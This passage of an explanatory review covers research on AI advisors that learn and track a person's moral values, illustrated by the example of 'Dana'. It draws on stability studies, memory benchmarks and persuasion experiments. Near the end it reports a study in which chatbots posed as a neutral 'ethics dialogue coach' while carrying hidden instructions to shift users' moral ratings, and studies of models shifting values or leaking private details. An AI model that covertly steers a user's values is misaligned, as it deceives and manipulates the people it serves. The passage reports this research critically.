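The profile adds 6 points to the value model's accuracy, and 12 on contested questions, so it clearly contains information about the person. But most of this benefit disappears when the profile is used to steer the language model, where it adds less than 2 points overall. The steered language model is less accurate than a value model given no information about the person. An advisor might do better to use the value model for predictions and the language model for conversation.

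Steering beat putting the answers in the prompt by 2.6 points, though the two were about equal on contested questions. This comparison may not hold for current language models, which are much better than Llama-3-8B at using long prompts.

VISTA chooses each question using a version of information gain that measures how much the answer would help predict the person's other answers. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the first question's score. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8 of the 131 available questions and achieved 94% of the gain from asking all of them. The first two questions alone provided 70%. A standard adaptive test, which places everyone on a single scale, achieved 31% after about seven questions and 42% with its best stopping rule.

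Answers to eight questions brought 94% of the improvement in accuracy that a full set of answers brings, and the full improvement is only a few points. Most of the questionnaire was therefore redundant for this purpose, but the result does not mean that eight questions reveal 94% of someone's values.

The gains were small on PrimeX, a different survey of 858 Americans. Xu and colleagues kept the encoder they had trained on the World Values Survey and gave it 18 answers about general beliefs, such as whether the world is a safe place. The language model correctly predicted 63.3% of a person's answers when steered by that person's profile, compared with 60.9% when steered by an average profile and 62.9% when given the person's answers in the prompt. When the model wrote opinions in its own words, the profile raised agreement with the person's views by 1.2 points. The stopping rule also worked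 less well and kept 62.5% of the gain after a quarter of the questions.

The steered model was least accurate for people with unusual views. When a person's answer on PrimeX differed from the majority's, the model predicted that answer correctly only 24% of the time, up from 13% with the average profile. An advisor with this accuracy would usually attribute the majority's opinion to someone who rejects it.

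Dana's decision also differs from a survey question. Her views on religion and immigration may not help much to predict whether she would fly to see her parents. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that general moral values predict everyday behaviour less well than values tied to a particular context. They leave concrete dilemmas to future work.

### Which kind of profile can a person correct?

An advisor could keep Dana's answers and put them in the language model's prompt, or it could store a vector, a list of numbers like the one VISTA uses. It could also store a short written summary. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), a language model read a person's ratings of things like offensive comments and political statements, then described the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the person's other ratings.

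The researchers measured how much each kind of profile improved predictions over knowing nothing about the person. The original ratings helped most. The written summaries kept more than 70% of that improvement on the four large datasets, and usually predicted better than a list of facts such as age and gender, except on a political survey, where party and ideology explained a great deal. One of the four datasets covered moral judgments, but its "raters" were individual values, rights and duties instead of people, so it doesn't show how well a summary captures one person's moral outlook.

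| Stored as | Prediction | Can the person inspect it? | Can the person correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers in the prompt | Best in Sorensen and colleagues' tests; equal to or below a vector in Xu and colleagues' | Yes, but they don't show what the system concludes from them | They can change an answer, but not a wrong conclusion |
| Written summary | Keeps over 70% of the benefit of the original answers | Yes | Yes, by editing a sentence |
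| Vector | Equal to or above answers in the prompt | No | Only indirectly, by giving more answers |

Researchers can partly interpret a vector. Xu and colleagues found that the main direction in which VISTA steers on the World Values Survey runs from less to more religious and traditional. But they needed a statistical analysis of many people's profiles to find this, and Dana could not use the result to work out which of her 32 numbers was wrong or what to change it to.

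People can correct a model by editing their summary only if the edit changes the predictions in the way the words suggest. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by showing a language model two summaries and two sets of predictions and asking it to match them. It succeeded 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. For example, when the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, a summary that stressed individual liberty led to a prediction of "moral", and one that stressed the collective good led to "immoral". The researchers did not ask people whether they felt well represented by their summaries, and left that to later work.

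Editable profiles are already common in research on recommendation systems. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes written profiles for films and travel that let users delete wrongly inferred dislikes. *CLEAR* (2026) gives a user's edits priority over what the system infers from their behaviour. A moral advisor would need such corrections even more, because different values can explain the same answers, and the model that writes the summary may simply pick one.

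Suppose an advisor summarizes Dana's values as "Puts family above the climate," and she changes this to say that she flies when her parents need her. If her edits always take priority, the advisor will stop learning from flights she regrets, as she wants, but it will also accept a description that makes her sound more principled than she is. Keeping her original answers and choices alongside the summary would let the advisor accept her edit, point out that nobody was ill during any of her four trips last year, and ask whether the edit describes what she does or what she would like to do.

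## How stable and accurate are the values these methods find?

Suppose the advisor asks Dana on Monday whether she would fly home for an ordinary weekend, and she says no. On Thursday it asks again, and she says yes. The values it records for her depend on the day it asks. Most of the methods described so far would miss this because they collect a person's answers only once. Other researchers have tested for it by giving the same people the same moral choices several times, usually about who should get a kidney. People are very consistent on easy cases but less so on hard ones, from which an advisor learns the most about an individual.

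### The same choice over ten sessions

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two kidney patients 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, three intended to be easy and three hard. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They ran the study first with four features per patient and then with five, and analysed only people who had given at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

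The stability score is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It ranges from 50% for an even split to 100% for always choosing the same patient. Someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would score about 59% on average, because tosses seldom split exactly evenly.

On the easy pairs, average stability was 99% or higher. On the hard pairs in the second study it was 86 to 88%, so people departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time. In the first study only one of the "hard" pairs really divided people, and on that pair they departed from their usual choice 10% of the time. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give two different answers about 24% of the time when asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Stability also varied a great deal from person to person. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer on any of the six pairs,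 while a few chose each patient equally often on a hard pair.

Carelessness does not seem to explain why people's answers changed. People in the second study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 on one pair. The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either, since people were 99% stable on an easy pair that differed in all five features. Answers changed most when the two patients scored nearly equally under the person's own weights, as a choice model predicts.

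The 99% is less reassuring than it looks because nearly everyone chose the same patient in the easy pairs. Those answers would not help an advisor tell one person's values from another's. It would have to learn those differences from the pairs where people disagree, and answers to those pairs are less reliable.

The problem also appears in decisions that don't involve kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which causing one death would save five people, then repeated the questions about a week later. On a seven-point scale, 49% of the ratings changed, mostly by a small amount, but 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other.

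### What unstable answers do to a model

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. These are the average results from the second study for one type of model.

| Models compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two sessions of the same person | 79.6% |
| Two different people | 73.4% |
| Two sessions of an imaginary person who always follows one fixed rule | 88.6% |

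Models fitted to the imaginary person's perfectly consistent choices still disagreed about 11% of the time, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Too little data could therefore explain about half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. The rest suggests that people weighed the patients differently from one day to the next.

People disagreed with one another only slightly more than with themselves, but a like-for-like comparison would probably show a wider gap. The models used to compare different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, which makes them more reliable than the single-session models used to compare each person with themselves.

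In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose between pairs of patients, each described by eight features, over three to five sessions. When a pair was repeated, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. They then split participants at the midpoint on two measures: how stable each person's answers were, and how stable the models fitted to those answers were. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, errors also tended to rise with the number of questions asked since the model was trained, though the whole study took little more than a week.

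Giving a model information about how stable each person's choices are does little to improve its accuracy. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) added a stability score to models trained on a whole group's choices about who should get a kidney, and accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. A stability score can show that someone's choices vary, but it doesn't predict which option they will choose next time.

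Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. If Dana gives her usual answer to a question 86% of the time, even a perfect description of her values will predict her answer only 86% of the time. The 90% accuracy of the kidney models may therefore be close to the best possible.

### How people say they decide

Some of the instability makes more sense when people explain their answers. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public and included two pairs of patients on which answers had often changed in Boerstler and colleagues' study. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one pair and 12 to 8 on the other.

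Eight interviewees settled hard choices by a single feature, though not all used the same one. One chose by years of life gained "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another decided that everything else cancelled out and went by time on the waiting list. Four gave each patient points. One person put more weight on waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar, which a model with fixed weights cannot represent. Many interviewees said that weighing features best described what they did, but they could rank the features' importance only roughly.

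Four of the 20 people changed their opinion while explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. If such people make different assumptions about the missing details on different days, their answers will change even though their values have not.

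People also gave different reasons for using the same feature. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested the patient would not look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. A choice model could give drinking the same weight for both groups, but they might well disagree about a patient who had stopped drinking.

Predictive accuracy is again a poor guide to whether a model has captured reasoning based on thresholds. Cousins and colleagues also tested their models on a simulated person who gave a patient one point for gaining more years of life, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years, with some random variation. An ordinary weighted model predicted 74% of this person's choices, and the model that could represent the thresholds predicted 76%.

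### Choosing questions when the answers waver

VISTA chooses each question based on the answers so far, a method called active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that this method assumes the person's preferences stay the same during the questioning, the model can represent how the person decides, and the answers are not too noisy. The kidney studies give reason to doubt all three assumptions.

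The researchers tested the technique on simulated people, whose true weights they knew. They asked each one up to 50 questions and compared two forms of active learning with choosing questions at random. The better form picked the question with the highest expected information gain.

When a simulated person's weights changed partway through, this method recovered well if there were five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it often did no better than asking random questions for the rest of the test, and sometimes did worse. Answers from before the change still influenced which questions it asked.

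When the model had the wrong form, active learning kept its advantage over random questions if the model left out only a few interactions between the person's weights. The advantage shrank as the person relied on more features that the model did not include. For people who decided by if-then rules, active learning was at best slightly better than random questions.

Active learning worked better when the noise was in a person's answers than when it was in their weights. In one simulation, the person had fixed weights but sometimes gave the wrong answer, mostly on close calls. Choosing questions by information gain still beat choosing them at random, even with a lot of noise. In another simulation, the weights themselves varied from question to question, and active learning lost nearly all of its advantage. An advisor would see only inconsistent answers in both cases, so it could not easily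 tell whether active learning was helping.

Boerstler and colleagues note that close calls are the best evidence of where one consideration starts to outweigh another, but are also the questions people answer least consistently. An advisor that looks for Dana's tipping point between family and the climate will therefore keep asking her the questions on which a single answer is least reliable.

### Is there a fixed set of values to find?

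These methods assume that Dana has values the advisor can measure, even imperfectly. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that she may have no fixed set. They argue that people construct and reconstruct their moral values to suit the situation and the available options. In psychological experiments, people have judged the same harm differently depending on how it is described, for example as an action or a failure to act. Liu and colleagues add that people can represent any event in several ways, each emphasising something different, and that no objective standard makes one of them right. Dana could therefore never enter her "true" values free of such influences.

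On this view, an advisor that corrects Dana's inconsistencies would remove something useful, because people need to respond flexibly to new situations. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which applies a person's stated principles to every case. They think an adequate advisor would have to learn how each user's priorities vary across every situation in which that user might consult it, and that such a system might as well count as artificial general intelligence. Language models can now take in a description of almost any situation, so that obstacle is smaller than it was in 2022, but it is still hard to learn how Dana in particular would respond to each one.

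A defender of value learning can reply that some values last for months or years even if people apply them unevenly. Dana may care about the climate all year and still waver over one weekend. The defender can add that a model's predictions can include uncertainty, such as a 55% chance that she would fly.

The claim that general values are much steadier than judgments about cases has less support than one might expect. The kidney studies lasted two weeks at most, so they cannot show stability over months. If the claim were true, questionnaires about general moral principles should also give much steadier results than dilemmas do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared the two using correlations between people's first and second answers, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another. Their dilemmas scored 0.66. In two earlier studies of a widely used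 questionnaire about moral principles, the scores for its five themes ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 and from 0.46 to 0.75. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found no systematic difference between the dilemmas and the questionnaire.

Reporting uncertainty works better because people waver most on choices where a choice model already gives odds near 50%. But the model's uncertainty covers only the possibilities it includes, as Dana's guilt about her parents showed. And if her weights change, a model fitted last week will still report the same confidence as before.

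People gave the same answer to a hard question 86% of the time over two weeks, which counts against the strongest version of the objection, that people make up their values afresh each time. But these studies changed only the layout of the question, so they barely test Liu and colleagues' main claim that values vary with the situation. Until a study varies the situation, an advisor would be safer recording what Dana says about ordinary weekends as a fact about ordinary weekends than as her general ranking of family and the climate.

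### Noise, context and change

Dana's two answers could differ for three kinds of reason, and the advisor should treat each differently.

| | What happened between Monday and Thursday | Pattern if the advisor keeps asking |
|---|---|---|
| Error in measurement | Nothing relevant; she misread the question, or found the options almost equal and just picked one | Yes and no in no particular order |
| Dependence on context | Her mother sounded lonely on the phone | Answers that vary with the circumstances |
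| Lasting change | She came to think that ordinary visits matter more than she had believed | No up to some point, then yes |

Repeated questions can help separate random variation from real change. If Dana's answers vary as much within an hour as they do over a month, there is little reason to think her values changed during the month. The order of her answers matters too. Suppose she says no five times and then yes five times. Her stability score is 50%, the same as if she had alternated, because the score ignores order. But a single switch would be unlikely if she were answering at random, since only two of the 252 ways to arrange five of each answer contain just one.

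Even a sustained shift in a person's answers would not prove a lasting change in her values. If her father were ill for three months, her answers might switch to yes and stay there until he recovered. The advisor would have to know about the illness, or wait until it was over, to see that her answers depended on it.

Choices also don't show whether a change is an improvement. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the most stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these participants had worked out what mattered most to them or had got tired. Forced choices also hide indifference, because a person who considers two patients equally deserving must still pick one. When asked the same question again, people who remember their last answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

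Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI also needs people's reasons. Dana might say on Thursday that her mother had sounded lonely, which suggests that her answer depends on context. Or she might say that she had thought it over and been too strict on Monday, which suggests that her view has changed. If she can't say why she answered differently, she may see the two options as nearly equal. Her explanation is also evidence, but she may have only just arrived at it, like the interviewee who started counting working hours halfway through a decision.

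## How can the model keep up as a person's values change?

Suppose Dana spends a year reading about climate change and concludes that she has been making excuses for her flights. Unlike her wavering between Monday and Thursday, this change lasts. An advisor that relies on her old choices would keep giving her advice based on a view she has given up. To keep up, it could give old evidence less weight, look for when her choices changed, keep dated versions of her profile, or ask her whether her view has changed. Researchers have tested versions of these methods, mostly on simulated people. The most complete design for an advisor that follows a person's changing values is still a proposal.

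### iSAGE, a proposed moral mirror

The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu described in 2017 applies the principles its user enters, which stay the same until the user edits them. Both philosophers later helped to write *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), which treats this as a weakness. The paper argues that people often learn what they value by looking at their past choices, and that those choices also shape their values. One of its examples is an environmentalist who has to fly to see family.

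iSAGE ("individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics") is a proposed language model that would be fine-tuned on material the user selects, such as reflections on ethical topics, social media posts, questionnaire answers and transcripts of conversations about moral dilemmas. It could also use speech recordings and data about behaviour. Connections to email, financial records and fitness trackers would keep it up to date.

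When a user asked for advice, iSAGE would describe the kind of person who makes the choices this user has made, list the values that person puts first, and infer what that person would probably do now. It would also state its confidence and show the factors it relied on and the weight it gave each. The user could reject the description, and Giubilini and colleagues think working out why would still be a step towards self-knowledge.

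People tend to remember their past choices in a flattering way, so a dated record could reveal changes they had missed. In one example, Alex cares deeply about her family but takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE infers from her calendar and email that her visits home are becoming less frequent, and suggests video calls before her next trips. It also reports that family has become less important to her, relative to her career, over the past year.

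Those two reports are hard to reconcile. If Alex values her family as much as ever, the missed visits are a gap between her values and her conduct, and the video calls would help. If her values have changed, there may be no gap. Her calendar, like Dana's bookings, doesn't show which is true, so iSAGE would have to ask her.

iSAGE might also forecast how a person's values will change after a major life event, an idea that Giubilini and colleagues call "highly speculative". They describe their contribution as "theoretical only" and present no built system. They cite evidence that language models can infer preferences from information about a person, but add that nobody had yet tested this ability for personal moral guidance.

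They also worry about how iSAGE's account of a person's values would affect that person. Someone who thinks of herself as an environmentalist might learn that she has not lived up to it, get discouraged and abandon the cause. Users might also come to doubt their own ability to describe themselves. A forecast could also be self-fulfilling. If iSAGE told Alex that her career would soon matter more to her than her family, she might begin to live as though it already did.

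### Giving old choices less weight

The choice model of Dana's flights shows how old evidence can slow an advisor's learning. The advisor was comparing two hypotheses, "family first" and "climate first". The arithmetic is easier with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "family first" to that of "climate first". At 0, the two are equally likely. With the weights used before, each flight adds 1 and each skipped visit subtracts 1.

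After three flights the log-odds are 3, which puts "family first" at 95%. Suppose Dana then changes her mind and stays home. Three skipped visits only bring the log-odds back to 0, and a fourth tips the advisor towards "climate first". At last year's rate of four visits, the switch would take a year.

The advisor could instead halve the log-odds before it counts each new choice. Three flights in a row would then raise the log-odds to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. One skipped visit after that would bring them to 1.75 ÷ 2 − 1 = −0.125, so the advisor would already slightly favour "climate first".

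However, this advisor can never be very confident in either hypothesis. Each flight adds 1 to half of the previous total, so the total approaches 2 but never passes it, and even a hundred flights in a row would leave "family first" at about 88%. The advisor also reacts to noise. After halving, Dana's earlier choices together count for less than 1, so her latest choice always decides which hypothesis is ahead. Someone who does put family first still skips 27% of visits in this model, and the advisor would favor the wrong hypothesis after each skipped visit.

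Milder discounting is a compromise:

| Log-odds kept before each new choice | "Family first" after three flights | Skipped visits needed to reverse the verdict | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 4 | Approaches 100% |
| 80% | 92% | 2 | 99% |
| 50% | 85% | 1 | 88% |

Discounting older data does less harm when there is plenty of data. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) used discounting to train a language model on thousands of comparisons between answers. They multiplied each comparison's weight by a fixed fraction for every time step since the comparison was made. With a fraction of 0.95, a comparison 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one.

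They simulated the changes in preference. In one test, opinions on world issues drifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians, and discounting beat equal weighting by nearly 10 percentage points. When preferences changed suddenly near the end of the data, the advantage reached 20 points. When preferences stayed the same, discounting did no harm. Adding the date to each comparison without discounting hardly helped. The model was Llama 2 7B, which is small and old by current standards, but the main reason for caution is the amount of data. A system with 10,000 comparisons can neglect half of them and still have plenty, but Dana's advisor has only four flights to learn from.

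### Looking for a break

An advisor can also give every choice full weight until the evidence suggests that the person's values have changed, then count only the choices made since the change. Suppose Dana flies three times and then stays at home three times. If she put family first throughout, the probability of that sequence is 0.73³ × 0.27³, or about 0.8%. If she switched to "climate first" after the third flight, it is 0.73⁶, or about 15%, which is about 20 times higher. An advisor that had given such a switch a 1 in 20 chance beforehand would now assign the two explanations about equal probability.

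This is only slightly faster than waiting for a fourth skipped visit, but the advantage grows as the record gets longer. After 30 flights, an advisor that just adds up the evidence needs 31 skipped visits to change its verdict. One that looks for a break still reaches even odds after three, because the earlier flights are equally probable under both explanations.

### Noticing a change in conversation

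Dana will probably say something that reveals a change in her values long before she changes how she travels. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) points out that most tests of AI memory check whether a system can recall a fact, and overlook failures such as reusing an outdated preference or overwriting one that is still accurate. Several newer tests look for these failures.

In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models long conversation histories of 20 invented people whose preferences changed over time. The best models picked the right reply from four options only about half the time. They scored 60 to 70% on recalling facts and tracking changes, but 30 to 50% when they had to apply a person's latest situation to a new request.

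People often reveal a change without stating it. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. They don't mention cycling, but an assistant should stop planning bike commutes. The best language model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2%. In the simpler cases, it was right 92% of the time when asked whether an old fact still held, but only 30% of the time when the question took the old fact for granted. An advisor with this weakness would fail Dana if she no longer put family first but wrote, out of habit, "Family comes first for me, so which flight should I book?"

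*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test that covers preferences that change after life events. In one example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, then wants direct advice. The model reads six months of conversation and picks one of five replies. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 25 models, with 52.8%. On a sample of 200 questions, the newer Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%.

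All 25 models chose the outdated preference slightly more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly. It made up 29% of their wrong answers, rather than the expected 25%, and they scored only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The models therefore struggled mostly to work out the person's preferences at all. The scores are also low by design, because the test keeps only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

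Results were better in Jiang, Yuan and colleagues' *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which builds its users from anonymised social media activity. Its questions about changing preferences come after a short-lived interest, such as planning a cruise, has ended. Systems scored between 57% and 80%, and relied on the outdated interest in 26 to 51% of cases. GPT-5.5 did best when it kept a running written summary of the user and worst when it retrieved stored facts by topic, because a fact can match the topic and still be out of date.

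These tests mostly concern facts, tastes and conversational styles. Changes in moral values may be harder to spot, because people seldom have a single event to report, as they would with a broken leg.

### Keeping dated versions of the profile

Dana's choices may change only while her father is ill. An advisor that discarded her old profile when he fell ill would lose evidence that applies again once he recovers. It would do better to keep the profile and record the dates and circumstances in which it held.

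Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, built a memory along these lines. Each record contains a claim about the person, the evidence for it, the situations it covers and its status. A claim can be active, superseded by a newer one, or retracted, which means that the person has asked the system to stop using it. Dana's records might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Applies to | Status |
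|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to see her parents | Four trips last year | Ordinary visits | Superseded in March |
| Stays at home and rings them | Conversation in March, two skipped visits | Ordinary visits | Active |
| Takes the next plane | Conversation last year | Illness of a parent | Active |

Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem with two language models on *PersonaMem-v2*, an earlier set of questions about invented users. It scored 54% and 48%, about five points more than the best rival memory. Models that read the whole history scored higher, at 57% and 53%. The evidence, scope and status labels added less than two points over a plain list of claims. They may be useful to Dana mainly because she can read them, see when the advisor decided her view had changed, and correct it.

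Chao and colleagues got a much larger gain from a prototype that decides which memories are out of date as soon as new information arrives. It also checks related memories, so if a person moves house, it reviews what it has stored about their commute. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, the score on their test rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. The prototype was still weak on everyday requests that mentioned neither the old fact nor the new one, getting 32% of the simpler cases and 43% of the harder ones right.

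### Asking whether something has changed

Asking users to state how their values have changed may work better than any of this. When Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon only the relevant conversations, the models did no better than with the full six months of conversations. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 27% to 49% and Gemini 4 Argon's from 58% to 69%.

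The same researchers also have evidence from real people that guessing is risky. They followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate six relevant preferences before a planned event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be because people's answers ordinarily vary, and most participants were young and worked in data annotation or AI training. Still, an advisor that assumed a large change after every major event would usually be wrong.

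A good time to ask Dana may be after the third skipped visit, when the break calculation gives the two explanations about equal probability. The advisor could say, "You've stayed at home the last three times. Has your view of these visits changed, or did something get in the way?" Mentioning both possibilities makes her less likely to simply agree with the advisor's guess, though any question may influence her. If she confirms the change, the advisor should date it and keep the old record, because she may later decide the change was a mistake.

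### When the language model's own views shift

The language model that interprets Dana may change too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, had them debate or read about the subject, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading had a smaller effect on GPT-5, which changed 13.5% of its positions on political issues after reading long texts. Grok 4 changed 27.2%.

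The debates in Geng and colleagues' study were meant to persuade, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested. The study also measured the models' own opinions, which may shift without affecting how the models describe someone else's. But an advisor that has discussed flying with Dana for months has those conversations in its context, and might start to interpret her remarks differently. It would then record a change in the model as a change in Dana. One precaution would be to give a fresh copy of the model only her old and new answers and see whether it finds the same change.

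### The privacy cost of a long record

Every method of tracking change needs a history of the person's moral life, which is unusually sensitive. Giubilini and colleagues want users to give informed consent for each type of data, and suggest running iSAGE on secure dedicated machines or on the user's own device. A model on the user's device would have to be small, but that may be less limiting than it sounds. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a specially trained 4-billion-parameter model, small enough for many laptops, outperformed GPT-5 at inferring unstated preferences.

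An advisor that stores its data locally can still mention private matters at the wrong moment. One task in *PersonaMem-v3* is to answer an ordinary question without bringing up a sensitive event in the user's life. Gemini 3.5 Flash revealed private information in 36.6% of cases when it could see the full history, and in 6.5% when it worked from its own written summary.

Privacy also limits the research. *DynamicMem* (2026) simulates 15 months of activity across several apps for each user because researchers can't get such data from real people. As a result, nobody can yet say how well these methods would keep up with a real person over a year.

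Dana's record would also contain information about other people. Her emails may describe her father's health and her mother's complaints, and neither parent has agreed to let an advisor analyse this information. If Dana asks the advisor to forget something, marking it "retracted" is not enough, because HabitusMem keeps the raw history it uses to write its records. Deleting it from the raw history as well would protect her better, but it would also remove evidence the advisor needs to tell whether a value is new or one she has held before.

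## How far does talking with an AI change a person's values?

Dana's record might show that her view of ordinary visits changed in March, but if she spent the winter discussing flights with the advisor, the advisor may have caused that change. Experiments suggest that a short conversation with an AI can modestly shift people's moral judgments and priorities. In the best-controlled experiment, the shift faded within the same session, and the evidence for longer-lasting effects is weaker.

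### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate persuasion on 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants read about minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the same act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act with them and had hidden instructions to change their rating. In the other four, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

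The hidden instructions described the persuasive chatbot as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and told it never to reveal which way it was pushing. To make people stricter, it was to ask about foreseeable harm and who else might suffer, and to make them more lenient, to bring up motives and the pressures of the situation. An advisor could easily ask Dana the same questions without trying to persuade her.

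When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and was 4.7 two weeks later, though this comparison includes only 26 people. The average hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

The design makes it hard to tell how much of this the chatbot caused. It argued for leniency when a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5. Ratings tend to move in those directions anyway because of regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement is usually followed by one closer to the average. Suppose someone's rating of the manager varies around 5 from day to day. If she happens to choose 7, the chatbot argues for leniency, but her next rating will probably be closer to 5 even if she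 ignores it.

The steady average after the neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because the average would also stay the same if the high ratings fell as much as the low ones rose.

Teng and colleagues test for regression to the mean in their supplementary analyses by separating the neutral rounds that began with high ratings from those that began with low ones. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, whereas ratings did change after the persuasive conversations. The difference was statistically significant in both directions, though only just for leniency (p = 0.045; the usual threshold is 0.05). Regression to the mean therefore probably doesn't explain the immediate effect.

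Their reply is less convincing about the effect after two weeks. Over that time, high ratings from the neutral rounds fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the drop in the neutral ratings also narrowed the gap between the two groups. Their test starts from the ratings people gave just after the conversation, so it doesn't show how much of the gap remained. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random would have avoided the problem, because high ratings would then have drifted down equally whichever way it argued.

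The neutral conversations were not about the act, so they don't rule out the possibility that spending five minutes thinking about the manager leads people to moderate extreme ratings, whatever the chatbot's instructions are. Despite the paper's title, a rating of one act is also not a value, since a participant could become more lenient towards this manager and still care about fairness as much as before.

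Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from these ratings that people were unaware of the influence. They may be right, but people can also like a chatbot that they know is trying to change their minds.

### Chatbots that only help people think

An advisor shouldn't be instructed to persuade Dana, so a closer test is *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the experiment that found a temporary shift in 200 American adults' priorities. The researchers preregistered it, recording their plan in advance. They assigned 50 people to each of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and gave another 50 a fixed text to read.

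Everyone considered three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered questions about their own values. The AI appeared only for the second dilemma. It was instructed to help participants reason without recommending anything, and the instructions didn't mention any specific values.

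The main measure compares how much people value personal concerns, such as success and freedom, with how much they value social ones, such as tradition and care for others. Conversation moved people towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than the fixed text did, on a six-point scale. That difference is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations (written as d), where the standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the middle of the group to above 64 to 69% of it.

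Most of the shift came from people giving higher ratings to values like achievement and power. Their ratings of concern for others fell only slightly. By the next dilemma, which people considered without an AI, the groups that had talked with one were within 0.1 points of the fixed-text group.

The comparison with the fixed text helps rule out other reasons people's answers could have changed. Reading about a conflict between career and family, writing advice about it, and answering questions about values a second time might all make ambition more prominent, but the fixed-text group did all of this too. They also read AI-written points about the dilemma, which the researchers had combined from the same three models' outputs and labelled "Thinking partner". Something in the live conversations must therefore have produced the extra shift. It may have been the exchange itself, but the conversations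 also took about four minutes longer and could raise new points, whereas the fixed text only restated what was already in the dilemma.

The researchers suspect that the models' leanings contributed to the shift, since earlier tests found that commercial language models favour values typical of Western countries. All three models shifted people's values in nearly the same direction, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

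The advice people wrote also shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. Dana's explanation of her values may contain phrases that the advisor supplied an hour earlier. The researchers warn that a value profile collected straight after a conversation may partly reflect what the conversation brought to mind. They suggest measuring people's values beforehand or checking them again later.

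### Telling people what they value

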